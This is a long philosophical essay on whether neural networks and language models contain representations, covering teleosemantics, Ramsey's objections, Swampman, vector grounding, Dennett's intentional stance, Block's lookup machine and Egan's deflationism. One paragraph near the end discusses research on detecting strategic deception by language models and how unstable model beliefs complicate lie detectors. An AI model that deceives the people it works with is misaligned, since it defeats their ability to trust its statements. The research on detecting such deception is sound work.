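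| What makes the cell fire | "Small dark moving thing" | "Fly" | "Food" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fly | Accurate | Accurate | Accurate |
| An edible beetle | Accurate | Error | Accurate |
| A moving pellet | Accurate | Error | Error |
| An experimenter's electrode | Error | Error | Error |

Millikan's account supports reading the signal as "food". The consumer of the signal is the system that catches and digests prey, and a snap helped this system in the past only if the thing caught was edible, whether or not it was a fly. The signal is therefore in error when the pellet triggers it, even though the cell has responded as it always does.

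Karen Neander, another defender of teleosemantics, looks instead at the mechanism that produces the signal. Biologists explain how frogs see prey by saying which sizes and movements their visual system has the function of responding to. By this standard, the cell is working properly when it fires in response to a pellet. The frog gets nothing to eat, but its visual system has accurately represented a small, dark, moving thing.

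Dretske's account is harder to apply to frogs, since they do not have to learn to snap. Dretske thinks that what a state indicates can explain an individual's behaviour only if the individual has learned to use the state. If a frog did learn to snap because snapping brought food, then pellets would not have reinforced the connection, and Dretske could count the response to a pellet as an error. But each meal that strengthened the connection was both edible and small, dark and moving, so the difficulty about tape and corners arises here too.

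Shea chooses the relation that most directly explains how the system performs its task. If the frog's task is to get food, the presence of food at a certain spot directly explains why snapping there succeeds. The presence of a small dark moving thing explains it only because most such things in the pond are edible. This again favours "food", provided getting food is the right description of the task.

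Fodor argued that selection cannot settle such questions. If nearly all the small dark moving things around a frog's ancestors were food, a mechanism for catching food was equally a mechanism for catching small dark moving things. A defender of Millikan can reply that the ancestors survived because their prey was nourishing, not because it was dark. That correctly explains why snapping helped, but the prey's darkness and movement made the cell fire, so they are part of the history too. Millikan and Neander assign different contents to the cell's firing largely because they explain different parts of the same process.

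*The Concept of Representation in ML* describes a related problem, also due to Fodor, about the chain of causes between an object and the brain. An animal in front of a person reflects light, which produces an image on the retina, which produces activity in the brain. The activity depends on every link in this chain, so dependence alone cannot make it represent the animal rather than the light. Functional theories handle this case better, because what helped frogs or farmhands succeed was usually the object itself rather than the light on the retina.

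Coelho Mollo and Millière think it is misguided to demand perfectly determinate content from these theories if they are treated as scientific explanations. This seems reasonable for the frog. A biologist who knows what makes the cell fire and what makes snapping worthwhile can explain the behaviour without choosing between "food" and "small dark moving thing". But there may then be no fact about whether the frog's visual system is wrong about the pellet, which is awkward for realists who introduced functions to explain error.

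### Replies to Ramsey

A theory can settle what a detector's content would be without showing that the detector represents anything. Sprevak (2011), in *Review of Representation Reconsidered*, concedes that Ramsey's firing pin satisfies Dretske's conditions without being a representation. But he thinks there is room for a reply, because Ramsey himself distinguishes what makes something a representation from what determines its content. A detector's dependence on some condition may determine its content, while something else about the system makes it a representation.

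For Ramsey, that something else is serving as a surrogate that the system reasons with in place of the world. Sprevak sees no reason why only maps could play this role. Vision scientists treat an edge-detecting cell as part of a larger model of the scene, in which later processes use the cell's activity as a surrogate for an edge. This helps explain why a person's conclusions about edges are usually right. The "blocked" marks in the map robot's grid are similar, since obstacles reliably cause them and the search routine uses them to plan.

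Sprevak's reply works for detectors that feed into some further reasoning. It does little to defend the tape signal, which goes straight to the motors. Whether it applies to the frog depends on how much processing occurs between the cell's firing and the snap.

Rupert offers conditions for a narrower category, *mental* representation. A state qualifies if it is part of a system whose interacting components explain intelligent behaviour, if it helps guide behaviour towards the things it is about, and if its role depends on distinctively cognitive processing. One of Rupert's examples of such processing is backpropagation of error, which trains most artificial neural networks by tracing a mistake back to the connections that contributed to it.

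Firing pins and immune cells fail Rupert's test because they do not belong to systems that produce intelligent behaviour. Rupert takes no position on whether they represent in some wider, non-mental sense. Ramsey could object that this requirement excludes them because of where they are rather than what they do, the same problem as with restricting representations to organisms. The condition about processing answers that objection better, since nothing in a gun adjusts the firing pin after a missed shot.

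The philosopher Rosa Cao also emphasizes use. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) cites her 2022 work for how neuroscientists understand patterns of neural activity in functional terms. On this view, representations are mechanisms that have identifiable effects on behaviour or help to achieve some goal. This explains why researchers are not satisfied with a correlation. As a definition, however, it is still too broad for Ramsey, because the firing pin has an identifiable effect and helps the shooter achieve a goal.

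Shea's requirement of robustness excludes more cases. A gun does not reach the same outcome by different means in different circumstances, so its firing pin is not part of the kind of task Shea has in mind. The sensor robot is barely more robust, since a single barrier in the corridor stops it. Shea also expects the algorithm behind a task to have several stages with different contents, but the tape signal leads to a left turn in a single step. Immune systems are harder to exclude because they clear many kinds of infection, through many stages, and the body multiplies the immune cells that recognise an invader. Anyone who accepts Shea's view must either accept that immune systems represent infections or adopt Rupert's restriction to intelligent behaviour.

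### A duplicate without a past

If content depends on history, two physically identical systems can differ in content. In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and assembling a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a man. This "Swampman" would walk, talk and catch a ball exactly as the man does. But its brain states did not come from evolution or learning, so according to teleosemantic theories they represent nothing. Critics find this implausible, because the same processes occur in both brains when the man and his duplicate catch a ball.

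Many defenders accept the conclusion. On the selected-effects theory, the duplicate's heart does not have the function of pumping blood either, although it pumps, and biologists have no reason to give up their notion of function because of an event that will never happen. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Shea grants that Swampman has no settled contents at first, but holds that its states begin to acquire them once it interacts with the world and learns from success and failure. *What really lives in the swamp* argues that Swampman is more useful as an illustration than as a counterexample, and that the usual complaints about the thought experiment do not apply when it is used as an illustration.

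Coelho Mollo and Millière apply the case to neural networks. They imagine an untrained language model whose random starting values happen to match those of a fully trained model exactly. The two models would produce the same text, but Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that only the trained model's states would be about the world. They argue that without a history of selection, nothing makes some of the untrained model's outputs correct and others incorrect. In a variant, the untrained model goes through only the first phase of training and reaches the same values by luck. On their view, its states would then have only the contents that phase can establish.

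Ordinary copies of a model do not raise this problem. When someone downloads a trained network, the copy has its values because training produced them in the original, so it inherits the original's history. The thought experiments show that no probe or intervention alone could establish content of this kind, since these tests would give the same results on both models. Researchers would also need to know how the network was trained. Developers often know this in more detail than any biologist knows the history of a frog's ancestors, but outsiders may not.

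For some purposes the history makes no difference. Suppose a computer fault filled the map robot's memory with random values that happened to form a perfect floor plan. The robot would find its way round a new barrier as well as before. A normal history explains why the match between the grid and the building is not an accident.

### Text or the world

A large language model, such as the ones behind chatbots, first learns by predicting text. Developers show it a passage, have it estimate the probability of each possible next *token* (a word or part of a word), and adjust its internal values to make the actual next token more probable. The model converts each token into a list of numbers called a vector. When the model produces a sentence about rain, its internal states may be about rain or only about how people use the word "rain".

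Coelho Mollo and Millière call this the *Vector Grounding Problem*, after a problem that cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed in 1990 for earlier, symbol-based AI. Harnad imagined trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary, where each unknown string of symbols leads only to more unknown strings. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller updated the idea in 2020 by imagining an octopus that taps an undersea telegraph cable between two islands. The octopus learns the statistical patterns in the islanders' messages well enough to send replies, but it has never encountered a coconut or a tree.

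"Grounding" has several meanings, and Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only *referential* grounding, the connection between a representation and the thing in the world it is about, matters here. Harnad's solution was to connect symbols to sensory representations, but this leaves open how the sensory representations come to be about anything. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but argues that the problem is still unsolved.

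Coelho Mollo and Millière's solution has two conditions, both from teleosemantics. A state must carry information about something in the world, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. They think language models can meet the first condition because the people who write the text live in the world, and its structure leaves traces in what they write. The models get this information indirectly, but most people also know about enriched uranium only from what others have said or written, and their thoughts are still about uranium.

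The function is harder to establish, since success at predicting the next token depends only on the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore distinguish the *proximate* function of predicting tokens from any *ultimate* functions that a model performs by doing so, such as describing the world correctly. Their main argument concerns the training that follows text prediction, in which developers adjust the model to people's preferences. In a simplified example, judges compare pairs of answers and always prefer the more truthful one. Developers then make the preferred answers more probable and the rejected ones less so, which favours internal states that help to produce true answers. Because the truth of an answer depends on the world, these states acquire the function of tracking the world, and a model that later invents a fact misrepresents the world.

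The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objects that this later training is too marginal to determine whether a model's states have content, since models are already impressive without it. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that having content doesn't depend on being impressive, since many simple animals have states with content. In a later post on the paper, they also note that such training has become increasingly central to what models can do, which weakens the claim that it is marginal.

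A more serious difficulty is that judges can reward only what they believe to be true. If most of them share a misconception, training will favour states that track the misconception. The states' function may therefore be to track what judges accept rather than what is true, just as the function of the frog's cell may be to track small dark moving things. The question could be left open for the frog, but here the answer determines whether a model that repeats a popular falsehood has made an error or done what its states are for. Training on tasks with an outcome that a computer can check, such as whether a program runs correctly, better supports the claim that the states have the function of tracking something other than opinion.

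Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on the post, raises what is in effect Ramsey's objection. Engineers also tune simple feedback controllers, such as those that keep a machine at a steady speed, so that their internal states guide successful behaviour. If tuning by people is enough for content, these controllers have it too. A reply would have to show that a language model's states do something that a controller's do not. The history of training does not show that or identify which activations carry the content. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves say that a good theory of content for networks should identify the states that carry it and help predict what happens when researchers intervene on them.

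They argue more tentatively that text prediction alone can sometimes give states a function concerning the world. People can describe one situation in many ways, so a model with limited capacity may predict text more efficiently if it tracks the situation instead of memorising the descriptions. Their best example is a network that learned to predict legal moves from written records of the board game Othello. It developed states corresponding to the pieces' positions, and altering those states changed its predictions accordingly.

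Coelho Mollo and Millière restrict this argument to limited domains, and Othello does not sharply separate text from world, because the moves so far completely determine the board. If a player knocked a piece out of place and the written record omitted the accident, the network's state would match the record and not the physical board. One could call this an error about the board or an accurate representation of the game as recorded, and the training rewarded only agreement with the record.

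### Whether sensors would help

Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that a camera or a robot body is neither necessary nor sufficient for a system's internal states to represent the world, because that depends on which states the training selects and why. One of their examples is CLIP, a model that learns to match photographs with their captions. Its training rewards correct matches, and they see no obvious pressure on its states to track anything in the world beyond what matching requires. They also consider systems in which developers attach an image-processing component to a finished language model and leave the language model unchanged. Such a system keeps whatever connection to the world the language model already had, but the new component adds none by itself.

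Sensors can still matter because they change how a model is trained. In their post, Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss recent robot models, including Google's Gemini Robotics, that learn from images, language and records of movement together. Some of the states in these models persist because they help a robot choose actions that succeed. Similarly, the frog's eye cells have their function because they helped to catch food, and an eye that had never guided any behaviour would have no such function.

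Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind*, reach a similarly favourable conclusion about language models. They test the models against informational, causal, structural and teleosemantic theories, and argue that the models satisfy important conditions from each, so their case depends less on the details of any one theory.

Even if language models have contents, those contents may not match human concepts. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model may track features that matter for prediction or reward but have no word in any human language. A probe trained to find a familiar concept could then succeed because the concept usually coincides with the feature the model tracks. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to look for cases where only one is present, like the pellets in the frog example, which are not food.

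### The word "representation" in machine learning

The arguments so far rest on the assumption that machine-learning researchers mean roughly what philosophers and cognitive scientists mean by "representation". Sprevak and Fallon report that Nina Poth and Annika Schuster (2026) reject this assumption, arguing that the concept used in AI differs fundamentally from the concepts used in cognitive science and in the philosophy of scientific models. The differences concern semantic content, the ability to misrepresent, and use.

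Ordinary practice in machine learning makes the claim plausible. Researchers often call any vector in a hidden layer a representation of the input that produced it. In this sense, every photograph given to an image classifier gets a representation, whether or not later layers use the vector. It is also unclear what would make the vector false. The classifier may label the photograph wrongly, but the vector is still the one it computed from that photograph.

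*The Concept of Representation in ML* examines a case in which this relaxed usage leads to a much stronger claim. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the "Platonic Representation Hypothesis", according to which different AI models become more alike internally as they improve because they all approach the structure of a single reality. The evidence comes from measuring whether two models treat the same pairs of inputs as similar. *The Concept of Representation in ML* objects that such agreement does not determine what any state is about or when it would be wrong. It also cites a 2026 paper by Gröger and colleagues, in which many of the reported similarities disappeared after a correction for chance matches, which increase as models grow.

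Poth and Schuster's thesis concerns a concept, so it does not refute Coelho Mollo and Millière. A vector that researchers call a representation in the relaxed sense might also have a function, a use and conditions under which it is false. But if the thesis is right, a machine-learning paper's statement that a network "represents" the weather is not evidence that the network has a state that could be wrong about the weather. Establishing that requires finding out what training selected the state for and how the rest of the network uses it.

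## The intentional stance: representation as successful interpretation

Dennett starts from what a system does rather than from its inner structure or history. On his view, a system has particular beliefs and desires if an observer can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent that has them. An inner state of such a system counts as a representation because of its role in regulating the system's behaviour.

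In *True Believers*, which also appears in *The Intentional Stance*, Dennett (1981) holds that belief is objective, but that people can discern it only by adopting a certain strategy of prediction and can confirm it only by seeing how well the strategy works. He places this view between two others. One treats having a certain belief as a fact about a person's insides, like having a virus. The other treats it as a matter that depends on who is judging, like having style.

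### Three ways to predict a system

An observer who takes the *physical stance* predicts a system's behavior from its physical make-up and the laws of physics, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. An observer who takes the *design stance* ignores the physical details and assumes the system will work as designed. Anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring by looking at its dial, without knowing whether it contains a spring or a battery. But this prediction may fail if someone fills the clock with liquid helium, and the observer then has to return to the physical stance.

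An observer who takes the *intentional stance* treats a system as a rational agent. The observer first works out which beliefs the system ought to have, given its situation and purpose. Dennett's working rule is to ascribe every truth that is relevant to the system's interests and available from its experience. For example, people in a room could count how many of the others wear glasses, but they normally do not know the number because it does not matter to them. The observer next ascribes the desires the system ought to have, such as survival and comfort, and desires for whatever it believes are the best means to them. The observer then predicts that the system will act in the way that would satisfy its desires if its beliefs were true.

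The observer can attribute false beliefs to the system but must explain how each one arose, for example through a lie from a trusted source. The observer also starts by assuming that the system is perfectly rational and weakens that assumption where the system falls short.

Suppose the map robot has hit the barrier in the north corridor. The robot has now encountered the barrier, and the barrier affects its deliveries, so the observer ascribes to it the belief that the corridor is blocked. The observer then predicts that the robot will take a detour, without needing to know anything about the grid in its memory.

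Dennett limits this procedure to cases where it gives people predictive power that they lacked before. This excludes a lectern, which behaves as if it believed that it stood at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to remain there. People already knew that the lectern would stay put, and chose the belief and the desire to fit.

The philosopher Robert Nozick also objected that Martians who could predict every human movement from physics would not need the intentional stance, which suggests that belief exists only for observers with limited powers of calculation. Dennett replies that the Martians would miss a real regularity unless they saw that different movements can amount to the same action. A stockbroker who orders 500 shares of General Motors, for example, could have dialled with different finger movements or used other words, and the market would have gone on in the same way.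 The Martians could predict the broker's actual movements without seeing that all these alternatives amount to the same order.

Dennett uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule. Like the Martians, anyone who knows the rule can predict every future state of the grid perfectly. In principle, a pattern of about 10<sup>13</sup> cells could work as a general-purpose computer and play chess. An observer who recognised the chess player could predict what it would do next by looking for a good move, instead of calculating trillions of cells through many thousands of steps.

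### Noisy bar codes

Dennett compares beliefs with centres of gravity. A centre of gravity is an abstract point that no one expects to find by cutting an object open, but physicists take it seriously because it helps describe real forces. He contrasts it with useless abstract points, such as the centre of the smallest sphere that encloses every sock he has ever lost.

Dennett (1991) gives a more exact account of the difference in *Real Patterns*. In his example, a computer program prints six frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white dots, starting with black, which produces five black bars. But the program also prints some dots in the wrong colour at random, and the share of wrong dots differs between frames.

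Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. Following the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, Dennett calls a series random if no exact description of it is shorter than the dot-by-dot list. A pattern is real if some description that uses it is shorter than that list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

One such description gives the rule for the bars and then lists the exceptions. Picking out one dot among 900 takes about 10 bits, so this works well for a frame with nine exceptions and fails for a frame with ninety. A better code records whether each dot fits the bars and then compresses that record, using short codes for long runs of dots that fit. If *p* is the share of wrong dots, the shortest possible record averages 900 × *H*(*p*) bits, where

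*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*).

| Frame | Wrong dots | Bits to list them one by one | Bits with the best code |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1% (9 dots) | 90 | 73 |
| B | 10% (90 dots) | 900 | 422 |
| A and C | 25% (225 dots) | 2,250 | 730 |
| E | 33% (297 dots) | 2,970 | 823 |
| F | 50% (450 dots) | 4,500 | 900 |

The rule for the bars adds a few bits to each figure. By Dennett's criterion, the bar code is therefore real in frames A to E but not in F, although the same program printed all six.

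A sender cannot get around the criterion by giving each frame a short name. The receiver would need a name for each of the 2<sup>900</sup> possible frames, and those names would be as long as the frames themselves.

A pattern can meet the criterion even if nobody notices it. If the sender converted frame B to hexadecimal, people would see no bars, but the same short description would still exist. Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, describes Dennett's patterns as regularities that exist objectively because of mathematical facts about compression.

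However, one set of data can contain several real patterns. Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot in a series like frame E. Jones uses the plain bar code and expects to be wrong a third of the time. Brown finds some order in what Jones treats as noise and uses a much more complicated rule that is wrong only 5% of the time. Both make money if they allow for their own error rates. Jones can defend his simple rule because it takes less work and leaves time for more bets, even if Brown calls his pattern a mere appearance. Dennett holds that both patterns are real, and that the choice between them depends on how much harm errors do and how much work the calculations take. Engineers make the same kind of choice when they use Newton's mechanics instead of Einstein's.

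### Two world models for one robot

Dennett applies this to people through an imaginary woman called Ella. Jones and Brown interpret Ella's beliefs and desires differently, and over the years both predict her behavior well, but they go wrong on different occasions. They may even disagree about whether she will attempt suicide. Whoever is wrong can treat the failure as noise, as both do when they wrongly predict what she will order in a restaurant. If neither can improve their interpretation by studying these failures, Dennett thinks no deeper fact determines which one gives Ella's real beliefs. An interpretation can still fail outright, for example if its defender has to invent increasingly strange excuses for its wrong predictions.

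The same can happen when observers ascribe a world model. The map robot on the five-place floor took the longer route through the print room because its entry for the corridor from the kitchen to the library had been corrupted to 35 metres. Suppose Jones and Brown can watch the robot but not open it. Jones says that it wants the shortest route and has a false belief about the length of that corridor. Brown says that it has every length right but avoids passing through the kitchen on its way to somewhere else.

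Both interpretations predict the same route between every pair of places. But Jones regards the trips through the print room as mistakes caused by an inaccurate world model, while Brown regards the model as accurate and sees no mistakes. Dennett describes a similar case, in which two people interpret the same artifact as different Turing machines (simple abstract computers). They agree about everything the artifact will do but disagree about which of its actions are errors. Dennett says the question of which machine it really is has no answer.

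Jones and Brown can also intervene. If they send the robot from the kitchen to the library, its wheels register the true length of the corridor. Dennett's rule for ascribing beliefs implies that the robot should now know that length, so Jones predicts that it will start going through the kitchen, and Brown predicts that it will not. The two interpretations remain tied only if the robot never corrects its entries. In that case, Jones has to assume that it cannot learn lengths by driving, and Brown still has to assume that it has an unexplained dislike of the kitchen.

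An engineer could also open the robot and find the number 35, and a realist would take this to show that Jones is right. Dennett's position allows for this because it separates the claim that the intentional stance picks out a real pattern in behaviour from the claim that a similar pattern inside the system produces that behaviour. Both claims are true of the map robot. If builders had copied the same routes into the rows of a table robot, it would contain no entry for a corridor's length, so nothing inside it would support Jones over Brown or Brown over Jones.

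Fodor believed that the second claim is true of people too, because their beliefs are sentence-like structures in the brain. Dennett thinks some version of this may well prove correct, but denies that it has to be. To show why, *Real Patterns* includes a second set of frames, in which the black dots at first cluster only loosely around five positions. A program then repeatedly places a small window somewhere on the frame and gives every dot in the window the colour of the majority. Bars with fairly sharp edges appear, although no step printed any bars. Dennett suggests that language sharpens beliefs in a similar way, since a speaker has to put vague dispositions into definite words.

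*You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) applies the idea of real patterns to language in people and language models. It uses Dennett's example that people believe the moon is not made of cheese even if they have never thought about it. This suggests that there is probably nothing in the head that consistently corresponds to a belief, although the concept of belief is still useful for prediction.

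### The thermostat

A common objection is that this criterion gives beliefs to thermostats. Dennett accepts that it does, in a very thin sense. One can say that a thermostat believes the room is too cold, but almost nothing about the mechanism makes its states concern temperature. The same mechanism would regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to different equipment.

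Dennett then imagines giving the thermostat an eye that recognises shivering people, enough geography to conclude that it must be cold if it is in Winnipeg in December, and the ability to buy its own fuel. Each addition reduces the number of other settings in which the device could work, until in practice only one interpretation of its states is left. Dennett sees no "magic moment" in the transition from a thermostat to a system that really represents its surroundings.

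This explains why richer systems have more definite contents, but it doesn't answer Ramsey's question about function. The metal strip in a simple thermostat bends in the cold and closes a switch. It is a causal mediator, like the gun's firing pin, and the intentional stance adds almost as little here as it did with the lectern. Dennett could agree, since the thermostat is the limiting case on this view, but then the thermostat gives us no reason to think that its inner state works as a representation.

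### A machine that answers from a table

The table robot resembles a machine that the philosopher Ned Block uses in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* to argue against behavioural definitions of intelligence. Block considers the proposal that intelligence is the capacity to give sensible replies to whatever anyone says. The number of possible hour-long typed conversations is finite, so a very large team could in principle list all those in which one party's replies are sensible, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

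The machine stores this list. When someone types a sentence, it finds the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the person's next remark, it looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. It can talk sensibly about anything for an hour, but Block says that it has "the intelligence of a toaster". One of the programmers thought of any clever pun it makes.

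Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processes that produce it. He would count Martians as intelligent even if their minds worked very differently from ours, and excludes only certain kinds of process, such as looking up replies that someone else has worked out. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, shows it to be unintelligent.

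The obvious difficulty is the size of the list. Block supposes that there are 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains a hundred of them, which gives 10<sup>1500</sup> conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, because the proposal is about what intelligence is.

*True Believers* suggests a reply. Dennett points out that a small increase in what a system can perceive or do tends to increase its internal complexity by orders of magnitude. Brains are compact and fast, so they must have some efficient way of representing things. Success with the intentional stance is therefore strong evidence about what is inside a real system. The robots are a smaller example. If a robot can get any of four readings at each step, there are about 10<sup>60</sup> possible histories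 of a hundred steps. The map robot can handle all of them with only a grid and a search routine.

Block anticipates a similar reply, which changes the definition of intelligence to require that the system avoid such an explosion. Block says this concedes the main point, because the new definition includes a condition on internal processing. That seems right as an objection to a definition. Dennett writes that being reliably predictable from the intentional stance is all there is to being a believer, and a table of the required size, if it existed, would meet that condition. But researchers study systems of limited size, and Dennett's argument is much harder to dismiss for those systems.

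The two sides therefore disagree most about the table robot. If its table reproduces every detour of the map robot, an interpreter in Dennett's sense must ascribe the same beliefs to both. Ramsey would deny that the table robot has a map, since nothing in it stands in for the corridors. Defenders of functional theories could grant that its stored readings carry information about its past, but they would find no state whose job is to track which corridors are open. All of them can agree that the map robot represents the building, Dennett because the robot succeeds and the others because of what its grid does. Dennett ascribes at most a thermostat's beliefs to the sensor robot, because it never acts on what it should have learned about the barrier. Ramsey ascribes no representations to it, while on a functional theory its tape signal may represent a corner.

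### Whether a pattern can be a cause

Another complaint is that beliefs, if they are patterns in behaviour, cannot cause that behaviour. Dennett thinks this relies on too narrow an idea of causation. A restaurant that put a "Free Lunch" sign in its window would draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, because more passers-by in New York would come to believe that lunch was free. Changing the sign's meaning would affect the crowd much more than changing its colour or typeface. For Dennett, anyone who finds a predictive pattern of this kind has found a causal power, because experimenters can vary the sign's meaning, for example, and observe a difference in the crowd.

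This is close to Woodward's theory of causation, which Gładziejewski and Miłkowski use to argue that similarity causes success. But the experiments differ in what they change. Replacing the sign changes what people see, and the result does not show whether each person's belief is a separate state in the brain. Similarly, a barrier in the north corridor changes the routes of both the map robot and the table robot, so it cannot show which of them contains a map. Someone who wants to alter a network's world model from the inside needs to know which activations to change, and Dennett's reply does not identify them.

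### Ascribing states together or one at a time

Interpretation also differs from the realist approaches in ascribing many states at once. A single belief predicts no behaviour without some desires and further beliefs, so an interpreter has to ascribe a whole set that together makes sense of the behaviour. Realists, as Sprevak and Fallon put it, proceed piecemeal, since on their view whether a system contains one representation is largely independent of whether it contains another.

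In *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose* (2026), Shea argues that realist accounts of agency, including artificial agency, should add a requirement of *coherence* to their definition of agency through inner representations of goals. Shea uses the term loosely to mean that an agent should not act in ways that undermine its own aims. Interpretive accounts already have this requirement, because without some coherence there would be no pattern from which to ascribe goals.

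Shea describes a person at a buffet who wants both to eat and to keep their friends' respect. The person has to weigh these goals fairly consistently, because someone who favoured food at one moment and reputation at the next would achieve neither.

The map robot could fail in this way. Suppose its builders add a second goal, to keep the battery full, and put the charger in the mailroom. The robot sets out with the post, turns back after 20 metres to recharge, and sets out again. Its grid is accurate, and a separate state in memory for each goal guides the wheels. A realist can say all these states represent something. But the robot never delivers a letter, and an observer would predict its behaviour better by ascribing to it a desire to patrol the first 20 metres of corridor. On Shea's proposal, the robot is less of an agent than one that trades off its goals consistently, however good its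 map and route planning.

Shea adds that the danger grows as the mechanisms for choosing actions become more complex, so engineers who want to build agents will have to design or train them to be coherent. The argument is neutral between realism and interpretation as theories of representation, but it implies that finding an accurate world model in a network would not be enough to show that the network is an agent.

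The difference between the two approaches matters in practice for language models. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that a model deceives someone strategically only if it believes something other than what it says, so researchers must establish what a model believes before they can test a lie detector on it. But the beliefs a model appears to have change easily with context, and models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. An interpreter can ascribe a separate set of beliefs to each role or a single, unstable set to the model, and whether a given statement was a lie may depend on that choice. Finding an explicit inner representation might be enough to show that the model has a belief, but on the intentional stance the model could have the belief without one.

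Predictions also have to hold in circumstances that no one has observed. A comment on *grokking the intentional stance*, a LessWrong post, objects to arguments about AI risk that rely on the stance alone. The commenter argues that a system's past behavior as a rational agent does not explain why it should continue to behave that way in very different conditions. The commenter wants other kinds of evidence for that, such as details of the mechanism or of how training shapes such systems.

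## Views on which content is only a way of describing a system

Some philosophers accept that brains and computers contain real mechanisms but deny that the states of those mechanisms have contents of their own. They agree with Dennett that content depends partly on an interpreter, but unlike him they begin with the mechanism and think a scientist could explain how it works without saying what any of its states is about. Egan has developed the best-known version of this view.

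### One filter for light and sound

In *How to think about mental content*, Egan (2014) starts from what it takes for a machine to add. An engineer can map the machine's physical states to numbers. The machine adds if going into the state mapped to *n* and then the state mapped to *m* always causes it to go into the state mapped to *n* + *m*. Egan calls these numbers *mathematical contents*. The mapping compactly describes which states cause which, and it requires no special relation between the machine and the numbers. Orlandi (2026) explains in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation* that Egan compares this mapping with measurement. An object at 20 °C has a property that people locate on a numerical scale, but the number 20 is not part of the object.

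Egan's main example is a filter from David Marr's theory of vision. The filter smooths the image on the retina and then calculates where the light intensity changes sharply. A simplified version takes a row of intensities and, at each position, adds the two neighbouring values and subtracts twice the value in the middle.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
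| Output | – | 0 | 40 | −40 | 0 | – |

The output changes from positive to negative between positions 3 and 4, where the light gets brighter. Such a change of sign is called a zero-crossing, and later stages of Marr's model use zero-crossings to find the edges of objects.

If an engineer connected the same circuit to a microphone, its inputs would be loudness at six successive moments. The circuit would do the same calculation, but the zero-crossing would now mark the start of a sound. People would say that the circuit represents an edge with its original inputs and the start of a sound with the new ones. Egan calls this *cognitive content* and argues that it cannot be essential to the mechanism, because it changes while the mechanism and the function it computes stay the same. The circuit would also compute that function in a world where light behaved differently.

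For Egan, the *theory proper* of a cognitive mechanism specifies the mathematical function, the algorithm that computes it and the physical structures that carry out the algorithm. It also includes an *ecological component*, which is a set of facts about the normal environment, such as that sharp changes in light usually occur at the edges of objects. These facts explain why computing this function helps an animal to see.

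On Egan's account, what the states represent in the world belongs entirely to an *intentional gloss*, an informal description that scientists add to connect the mechanism with the ability they want to explain, usually described in terms such as "knowing where the cup is", and to sort the mechanism's operations into accurate ones and mistakes. The gloss can vary with the question. In a reply to a reader, Egan says that a scientist might interpret the frog's signal as "fly" to explain the frog's place in its environment, "food" to explain its survival, or "small dark moving thing" to explain how it catches prey. Egan sees no need to choose one of these contents as correct, a question on which Millikan and Neander disagree.

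Egan's view gives a different description of the map robot whose memory listed a 20-metre corridor as 35 metres long. The theory proper would specify that the robot adds up stored numbers and takes the route with the smallest total. The ecological component would record that the numbers normally match the corridors' lengths but that one currently doesn't. Together, these are enough to predict that the robot will take a needlessly long route, and calling the entry "false" is part of the gloss.

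A realist can object that Egan's ecological component already includes most of what "content" was supposed to add. Egan can accept Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's claim that similarity causes success and still deny that the similarity is a representation relation. So the two sides may predict the same result for every experiment on the robot.

Egan's argument that content varies with the environment can also be challenged. Orlandi points out that the same type of barometer can serve as an altimeter or a tyre gauge, depending on what it measures and the context. What the device's states represent may likewise depend on the system it belongs to, and they may still genuinely represent something in each system. Orlandi also thinks that uncertainty about whether a toad's cells represent "food" or "worm-like thing" does not show that they represent nothing, since many other interpretations are clearly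 wrong.

### Fictions and idealised models

*Fictionalists* go further than Egan and treat talk of neural representations as a useful pretence. According to Orlandi, they compare it to describing subatomic particles as tiny planets. Sprevak examined this option in 2013. It is meant to let neuroscientists keep talking about representations without having to explain how a brain state could have a meaning. But scientists also treat representations as causes of behaviour, and a fictional entity cannot cause anything. A fictionalist therefore has to find the real cause, presumably in the physical states that people pretend are representations.

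Coelho Mollo defends a less drastic view, *deflationary realism*. On this view, scientists take a model from public representations, such as maps and signs, and extend it to the brain. The model fits imperfectly, so nobody should expect a brain state to have every feature of a road map. But an idealised model can still capture something real, as physicists' models of frictionless surfaces do, so the imperfect fit does not make the explanation a fiction.

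### Studying the use of the word instead of defining it

In *What is a Theory of Neural Representation for?*, Richmond proposes asking what the notion of representation helps scientists do. Richmond argues that philosophers have been too quick to ask what representation is. They notice that neuroscientists explain things by citing representations, assume that these explanations work by attributing a special property to the brain, and then try to define that property.

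Suppose someone finds a computer on a beach and wants to know how it works. They could treat certain voltages as ones and zeros, guess that the machine adds, and look for parts that behave like steps in addition. This is much easier than describing the voltages one by one. Thinking of the voltages as representing numbers lets the finder use arithmetic as a model of the circuit.

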